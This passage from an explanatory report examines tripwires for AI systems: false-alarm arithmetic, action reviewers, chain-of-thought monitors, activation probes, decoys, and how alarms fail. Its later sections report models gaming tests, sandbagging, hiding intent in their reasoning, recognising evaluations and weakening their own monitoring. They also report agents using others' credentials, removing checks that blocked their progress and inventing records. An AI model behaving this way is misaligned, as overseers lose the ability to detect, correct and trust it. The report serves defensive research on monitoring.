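Axelsson then compared published tests of detectors with what his small site would need. A few detectors, mostly signature detectors, came close to the required false-alarm rate. The anomaly detectors he had results for were at least ten times worse than required. With the weaker detectors, between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would have been real. Those results are more than 25 years old and some came from simulated networks, so they are weak evidence of how accurate today's products are. But the formula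 still applies, and Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

His calculation treats each event separately, so it somewhat understates what real security teams can do. An intruder usually does several suspicious things, so a team can wait for two different alarms before it investigates. If two detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only one harmless event in a million. In practice, the same unusual but harmless event, such as a big software update, often sets off both.

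Monitoring fewer events can also raise the share of alarms that are real. If the detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 monitors only the most valuable files, it might cover 10,000 of the million daily events, including five of the ten harmful ones. It would then raise about five true alarms and ten false ones. A third of its alarms would be real, up from 1%, but it would no longer detect the other five harmful events.

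Decoys raise far fewer false alarms, because harmless activity hardly ever involves something that nobody is supposed to use. Suppose that decoys on the same network catch only one harmful event in ten, and that a backup program or curious employee touches one by accident once a month. They then raise about 30 true alarms a month and one false one, so 97% of the alarms are real. That share is far higher than for the detector that catches 99% of harmful events, although the decoys miss nine harmful events a day. A sensible operator would use both, and respond first to alarms from the decoys.

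Anyone using alarms on an AI model's reasoning or internal state faces the same arithmetic.

### Responding in time

An alarm prevents harm completely only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

with all four times counted from the moment the harmful activity begins. A late response may still limit the damage.

The four times depend on the rest of the system as well as the alarm. A team that reviews its network logs once a day will usually be too late to stop a thief who can copy the model weights in two hours, but will easily be in time if an egress cap stretches the copying to three months. An encryption key can leak in seconds, so any defense that relies on a person to respond is unlikely to protect it.

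False alarms make the time to decide much longer. At the rate in the top row of the table, the team gets about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten are real. If each takes five minutes to check, the team needs 84 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller team will build up a backlog or start skipping alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and analyses policies based on how long to wait before responding.

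An automatic shutdown avoids the delay of waiting for a person's decision, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that the alarm was false. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that stopped for one minute after each alarm on our example network would be down for nearly 17 hours a day. At 1 in 100,000, it would be down for about 20 minutes a day, and half of that time would follow true alarms.

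An automatic stop is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm done by stopping for false alarms. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, a correct stop has to prevent more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the harm that a wrong stop does. That ratio is 1 when half the alarms are real and 99 when 1% are. Pausing an experiment may waste a few hours of computing, but suddenly stopping a chemical plant can ruin equipment or hurt people.

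An automatic response to a false alarm can disable the computers it is meant to protect. In April 2010, after a faulty update, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and quarantined it. Many of the affected computers, including some in hospitals, restarted repeatedly. A human operator could hardly have made the same mistake on all those machines at nearly the same time, as the software did.

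Kim and Spafford designed Tripwire only to report changes. They discuss another tool that automatically locked any file it found altered, and worry that someone could trigger it by accident or that a badly written rule could do damage. An attacker might also set it off deliberately to lock out legitimate users, and an automatic stop that is easier to trigger is easier to abuse in this way.

Organisations can also respond to an alarm with something between an email and a shutdown. When somebody uses a honeyword, Juels and Rivest would let the system's owner choose whether to send a silent alarm, record more of the user's activity, move the session to a fake copy of the system, lock the one account or shut everything down until all users have new passwords. A reasonable policy is to automate the steps that are easy to undo and leave the harder ones to a person. This policy fails when only one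 of the harder steps would stop the harm and the person can't act in time.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures on detection times come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network-edge equipment that lacks the usual monitoring.

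These figures probably understate how long spies go undetected. Like the count of air-gap crossings, they include only break-ins that somebody discovered. They also include ransomware attacks, where the intruders announce themselves, so the measured time ends whether or not any alarm worked. But companies that catch an intruder within minutes may not need to hire Mandiant, and leaving them out would push the figures up.

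Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, it came from outside the organisation. Some malware remained in place for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they have already deleted the records of how the break-in began.

Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. This is sound advice for a team with few false alarms, but a team with 1,000 a day can't follow it.

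### The Target breach

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers from Target, a large US retail chain, even though Target's alarms had worked. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach, mostly from press reports and outside analyses because Target hadn't finished its own investigation.

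| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The thieves enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The thieves install malware for sending the data out, and a second security product raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | They install a newer version, which causes more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
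| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

Target therefore had about two days between the first urgent alerts and the start of the theft. According to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), the alarms "should have been impossible to miss". Even a response on 5 December would have prevented much of the theft, which continued for about two weeks. The attackers took only 11 gigabytes in total, about 1% of the size of a one-terabyte AI model, so an alarm set to detect the bulk copying of weights might not have gone off.

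The staff may have reviewed the alerts and misjudged them rather than simply ignored them. According to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, Target's finance chief told the committee that the company's systems had logged some of the intruders' activity and passed it to the security centre, where officials evaluated it. The Senate report notes that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and that staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often.

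Nobody seems to have published how many other alerts the team received that month, so it is hard to say how careless the decision was. The failure was serious if these were among five alerts that week, but most teams might have missed them among 5,000. In that case, Target's mistake was to run a detector that produced more alerts than its staff could check. OpenAI also had alerts in 2026 that went unheeded.

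The security product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team hadn't allowed it to. Deletion on 30 November would probably have prevented most of the theft. That day was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, at the start of the Christmas shopping season, and a wrong deletion that stopped the tills that weekend would have been very expensive. The managers who chose the setting couldn't have known that the next important alarm would be real.

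## Kinds of tripwire for AI systems

The tripwires that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* would monitor an AI's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking. A summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes each kind. A behavioural tripwire is a network of detectors around a confined AI that picks up escape attempts, such as a radio signal. An ability tripwire is a regular test that fires if the system gains a new skill, improves unusually fast or nears some limit, much like the capability thresholds in today's safety policies. A content tripwire monitors the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as changes in how it represents its final goals.

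If a tripwire fires, the developers shut the project down and destroy it. Bostrom expected that developers might grow impatient with repeated interruptions and undermine the tripwires, and that an advanced system might subvert them in some unforeseen way. He therefore thought tripwires most useful during development and alongside other methods. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says the developers would test the system without its knowledge, perhaps with "honey pots" that tempt a badly behaved AI to reveal itself. The guide also says that such controls may only stall a superintelligence, and that somebody else's uncontrolled AI could then overtake it.

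In 2017, Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires from semantic ones. A technical tripwire monitors how the AI runs as a program, and fires if, for example, the system modifies itself. A semantic tripwire monitors the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. The researchers compared semantic tripwires to *assert* statements, which halt a program when a condition that should always be true is false. Unlike an ordinary *assert*, a semantic tripwire should be stored where the AI can't read it.

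They thought designing semantic tripwires was not yet feasible, because nobody had developed most of the algorithms a real AGI would use. They advised researchers to work on technical tripwires and on where to place them.

Semantic tripwires have since become feasible, at least in rough form. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so another program can read at least part of a plan. Researchers can also train a detector on examples of a model's internal numbers without understanding how the model represents anything. Babcock and colleagues had assumed that designers would need detailed knowledge of the AI's algorithms and data structures. One of those colleagues, János Kramár, was building detectors of this trained kind at Google DeepMind by 2026.

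### Network and host sensors

The sensors furthest from the model are on the network and on the computers that an agent uses. A network sensor monitors where each connection goes and how much data it carries. A host sensor monitors what happens on one computer, such as which programs start and which files change. Both rely mostly on fixed rules. OpenAI lets its programming agent Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks those it doesn't want the agent to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An egress limit is a similar rule for the volume of outgoing data.

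These sensors need little computing power, and an agent can't change their results through persuasion. They mainly require staff time to keep their lists up to date. The sensors work well when an agent's job needs only a few destinations, but less well when the same connection could be harmless or harmful. For example, an agent that uploads code to a code-sharing site may be doing its job or leaking its employer's work, depending on what the user asked for.

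### Review of proposed actions

An action reviewer is a second AI model that checks what an agent proposes to do and can block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code had asked users to approve commands and file changes. They approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that people stopped paying close attention after a while.

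In auto mode, actions that only read files skip the review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. The reviewer checks nearly everything else. It reads the user's messages and the agent's exact commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it reconsiders the case step by step.

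When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user to step in, or shuts down if no user is present. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer and also stops a run after repeated blocks, in case the agent is trying to game the reviewer.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, while the two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% for 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In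 most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. That rate is acceptable here because the agent usually just has to try once more after a false alarm, but it would be poor for an alarm that wakes an engineer at night.

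Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

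Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether an upload would be public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

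BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment in which auto mode did worse. The experiment used 128 scenarios based on four common maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, with instructions that ranged from specific to vague. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the reviewer, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action. This account is second-hand, and an AI model labelled the actions with some human checking, but Anthropic's figure of 17% came from testing its own product. The gap between the two figures suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose.

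Action review uses a few extra tokens and adds a short delay for each action. Anthropic has stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for those tokens.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier sorts text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks what goes into the model, and an output classifier checks what the model writes. Developers use classifiers largely against people who want help with a crime, so these are often tripwires on the user rather than the model. Classifiers can also protect an agent from outsiders. Anthropic scans the web pages and files that Claude Code reads, and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attempt to hijack the agent.

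It is hard to tell how much this scan contributes, because Anthropic's latest models resist nearly all hijacking attempts without it. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against the latest models.

The usual way to build an accurate classifier is to give a language model a description of what to look for and ask whether the text matches it. An input classifier can stop a request before the model answers, while an output classifier has to delay the answer or cut it off partway. The main drawback is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

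Researchers used Google's Gemini models to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary programming requests, but 14% of harmless questions about computer security. This is a weakness in a classifier for cyberattacks, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a language model that reads another model's reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitoring revealed models subverting tests in programming tasks, deceiving users or giving up when a problem was too hard. These models exploited loopholes when they got the chance, although OpenAI had not deliberately trained them to misbehave.

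An agent's reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions leave unclear. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and it edits the test instead. The edit is legitimate if the test was wrong, but a reviewer who sees only the edit has to work out whether it was. The agent may have written in its reasoning that it couldn't fix the program and would make the test pass anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

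A monitor can prevent an action only if the developer makes the agent wait for the monitor's approval. Otherwise it can only raise an alarm afterwards. The monitor also has to process a lot of text, since an agent may write a page of reasoning before a ten-word command.

The alarm works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" in training didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. Anthropic therefore regards action review and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. The reviewer may still block an action when a model conceals its reasoning, and the chain of thought may reveal the purpose of actions that look harmless.

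### Probes on internal activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. A probe is a small program that reads these numbers and estimates whether something is true of the text, for instance that a user wants help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

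Here x₁ to x_d are the *d* activations at one layer, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights (separate from the model's), and *b* is a constant. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Researchers train the probe on activations from harmful and harmless examples, adjusting the weights and *b* until the harmful examples tend to score higher.

Suppose a model has only three activations, the probe's weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, *b* is −1 and the threshold is 0. A text with activations 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, which sets off the alarm. A text with activations 0.5, 2 and 1 scores 0.4 − 1 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.3, which doesn't. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.5 to reduce false alarms, the first text wouldn't set off the alarm either. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

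A text has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores. Averaging them works badly for long texts. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.94, and a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

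| Test requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Very long harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attack requests missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
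| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attack requests that an AI had disguised, missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because each extra stretch of text could trigger one. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every very long attack but also flagged 44% of the very long harmless requests.

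The great advantage of probes is their low cost. Because the model calculates its activations anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a classifier, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When 8% of requests went to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in the public versions of Gemini.

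Probes work better as a first filter than as the final check. If one request in 10,000 were for help with an attack, the selected probe would flag about 91% of those requests, but only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A probe also has to run where the model runs, because it reads the model's activations. A company that pays for access to a model over the internet usually can't see these, so it can't add its own probe.

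Predicting what an agent will do seems to be harder than recognising a harmful request. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent encounters planted instructions. The probe read the agent's activations just after it received such an instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey. Gao ran each case ten times. A randomly chosen obedient attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But when Gao set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

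A probe can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. Suppose that 6% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful case. Each harmful case then outranks 94% of the harmless ones. But a threshold strict enough to flag only 5% of harmless cases is higher than every harmful score, so the probe misses all the harmful cases.

Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and therefore treats the AgentDojo test, which had 38, as insufficient. Even so, if those cases are independent, the true detection rate is probably below 8%. A threshold can also perform differently on test data than on the data used to set it. On the same tasks, two other detectors with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20%.

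Results were better on two other datasets, where the detectors combined activations with features of the visible text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 64% of requests in high-stakes situations and predicted 72% of a model's refusals. At a 10% rate, the figures were 74% and 78%.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an agent goes through ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An agent that works all day may go through hundreds of checks, so Gao argues that developers should measure the false alarm rate per task rather than per check.

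Setting a threshold with a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate can be above 5% only if all *m* cases missed the top 5% of scores, which has a probability of 0.95^*m*. To bring that probability below 5%, the developer needs 59 cases. The same calculation for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives about 300,000 cases. In one test, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% rate, and so set no threshold.

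Harmful examples are usually scarcer than harmless ones, especially examples of a model misbehaving on purpose. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that with only one to ten harmful examples, probes generally worked better when trained on many harmless examples than on an equal number. Probes on larger models also needed fewer harmful examples. This makes it easier to train a probe for rare behaviour, but a developer still needs many harmful examples to measure how often the probe misses them.

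Gao's AgentDojo test used an ordinary small model that sometimes obeyed planted instructions, and Kramár and colleagues looked for harmful requests from users. Anthropic's figures for action review come from ordinary Claude models, altered requests and inserted attacks. None of this work used a model trained to misbehave, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well any of these alarms would detect a model with a hidden goal of its own.

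### Decoy files and credentials

Using a decoy doesn't require interpreting the model's reasoning. The decoy might be a fake password in a settings file, or a fake escape path, which Babcock and colleagues suggested basing on existing research on honeypots. It takes few resources to run, and since a fake password gives access to nothing, the first attempt to use it does no harm.

AI agents may set off decoys innocently more often than people do. A person seldom opens files at random, but an agent may search a whole folder to find one setting. In one case from Anthropic's log of incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials without asking. An agent like that would find a decoy password as easily as a real one. Opening a file that contains a decoy password is therefore fairly weak evidence of misbehaviour, while trying to log in with the password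 is much stronger evidence.

Even an attempt to log in with a decoy password doesn't show whether the agent is hostile or merely overeager, though either is a good reason to stop it. The decoy also has to look real to the model, so a developer may have to surround it with believable files and update them as the real ones change.

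## Where tripwires fail with capable AI systems

Researchers have mostly tested tripwires on models that make no effort to avoid them. A more capable model may know that the tripwires exist, guess what sets them off and change its behaviour to avoid them. Its developers can also weaken the tripwires, sometimes without meaning to.

### Events that nobody described beforehand

Developers often define what a tripwire should look for only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that the company often builds a fixed test when it identifies a new kind of failure, then runs the test on later models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI tracked 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, acknowledges that OpenAI's tests for unwanted communication between agents leave out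 agents working for the same user, although the company had noticed such communication internally.

Monitors built on language models partly solve this problem because they can apply a general standard instead of a list. OpenAI's monitor treats an action as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, which covers many actions nobody thought to list. OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records.

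Even a tripwire with a broad standard works only if the relevant activity reaches the monitor and somebody gets the alarm, so designers also have to foresee interference with the monitor. Two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and no automatic stop ended either run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

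### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a decoy password can leave it alone and still misuse a real one. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

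In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published results from testing the alignment of OpenAI's o3 model, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. Over one stage of training, the share of tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI returned to the result in March 2026, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. This stage of training was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests, so nobody had taught the model to look for them. OpenAI suspects that reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of training, which would tend to strengthen the habit.

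Later models have shown higher rates. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra system card and Infobae's account of an OpenAI study. The Anthropic figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The rows use different tests and measures, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Model and setting | Signs of evaluation awareness | Comparison |
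|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% | None given |
| Six OpenAI models, a test of respect for warnings | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% in similar real use |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | 43% | 32–36% for three other Claude models |

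The OpenAI rows count only awareness of being tested that a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic's figure comes from reading the model's internal state and counts a case only if awareness seemed to affect something the model did. Awareness that models don't write down appears to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found evaluation awareness in a study of 37 openly available models, so it isn't limited to the leading companies' products.

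A tripwire that hasn't been triggered is hard to interpret when the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

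It is less clear how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The simplest worry is that models behave well only in tests, and one small experiment supports it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a decoy shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

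OpenAI's study of six models, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found the opposite. The models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in similar real work. Many had guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the study still shows that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. A developer therefore can't correct for it just by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher.

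The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI simulated Astra's use inside the company by replaying old coding tasks, then asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Astra's better behaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on voiced awareness of being tested, though unvoiced awareness could still have contributed.

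However, OpenAI finds that newer models notice inconsistencies that older ones missed, so a realistic test that fooled one generation may not fool the next. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that developers can use to estimate how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. Tests can also remain useful for comparing models. In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

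### Reasoning that reveals less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why models often write down the reasoning that a monitor needs to see. On hard enough tasks they have to, because a transformer, the standard design for language models, can carry out a long series of steps only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On easier tasks they tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. The first reason is more dependable, but it applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing.

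OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. The system card attributes most of the decline in incriminating information to shorter reasoning that often omits the evidence a monitor needs. To measure control, OpenAI asked models to follow an arbitrary instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, while they solved a problem. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning when asked might also do so without being asked.

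OpenAI says that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor overall. It also found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed to complete a task. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing. These results are good reasons to keep using such monitors, especially ones that also check actions. But thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

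Developers can also make a tripwire less reliable by training against it. Suppose a monitor flags any reasoning about cheating, and training penalises each flag. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less in its reasoning, and training rewards both equally. This may explain why models learned to hide their intent in the 2025 OpenAI experiment on "bad thoughts" by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI sees the same risk in training against probes.

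The standard reply is to hide a model's chain of thought from the programs and people who grade it in training. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues describe indirect pressures that remain. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. People who rate answers may see the chain of thought and prefer models whose reasoning looks harmless.

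These limits seem to matter in practice. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that the reasoning was not directly graded to any significant extent. OpenAI doesn't know why this happened, but has ruled out the model's architecture as the cause with some confidence. The architecture raises a separate concern. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat part of its internal calculation before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

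It may be possible to train models to reason more openly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that concealment "need not be inevitable" and proposes rewarding reasoning that carries more information about the output. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of unaltered models. This is encouraging, but training for monitorability turns the measure into a target, so developers need a separate way to check that the reasoning is honest. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit without new evidence of alignment, but it hasn't published the limit.

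### Alarms that people override

Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect". They had no measurements of this, and AI developers don't seem to have published any since.

Tripwires may raise too many alarms for people to check carefully. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the model Astra received 34 serious flags. It also received minor flags on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, which is more than 200 for each serious one. To protect its security team's attention, OpenAI sorts alarms by priority and pages the team only for the highest. But if a serious alarm is ranked too low, the effect is the same as missing it. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage, the model sometimes avoided setting off a top-priority alarm.

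Stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time and may lose a company its lead over a competitor, so the people running it have a motive to believe that an alarm is false even when it is accurate. A company can reduce this temptation by requiring someone outside the project to approve any change to an alarm, but that person needs enough information to decide. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an alarm may have to leave out some details of what happened, since a manipulative AI could use them to influence whoever reads the report. Leaving out more details makes it harder to tell whether the alarm is false.

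### Trying again until the alarm is silent

When a tripwire goes off during development, the developer usually changes something and tries again. This is sensible, since tripwires are meant to reveal faults. But if the developer repeats this until the tripwire stops going off, every finished model will pass, whether or not it is safe.

Suppose that half of all newly trained models are safe, and that a tripwire catches 80% of unsafe models and never goes off for a safe one. Out of 1,000 models, 500 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones pass the first time, so a model that passes the first time has an 83% chance of being safe.

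The other 400 are all unsafe. The developers adjust each one and test it again, and each adjustment has a 10% chance of making the model safe. In every round, 10% of the remaining models pass because the adjustment worked. Another 18% pass while still unsafe, because the alarm misses a fifth of the 90% that the adjustment didn't fix. The rest go through another round. Of the models that eventually pass this way, 10 in 28, or about 36%, are safe.

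By the end, all 1,000 models have passed and about 357 of them are unsafe. A regulator who sees only the final test can't tell a model that passed on its first attempt from one that took 12, so developers should report the number of attempts with the result.

The damage depends on what the adjustments do. If each had a 50% chance of fixing the fault, 83% of the models that passed after a retry would be safe, the same share as among those that passed the first time. If the adjustments mainly taught models to avoid the alarm, the share would be lower than 36%.

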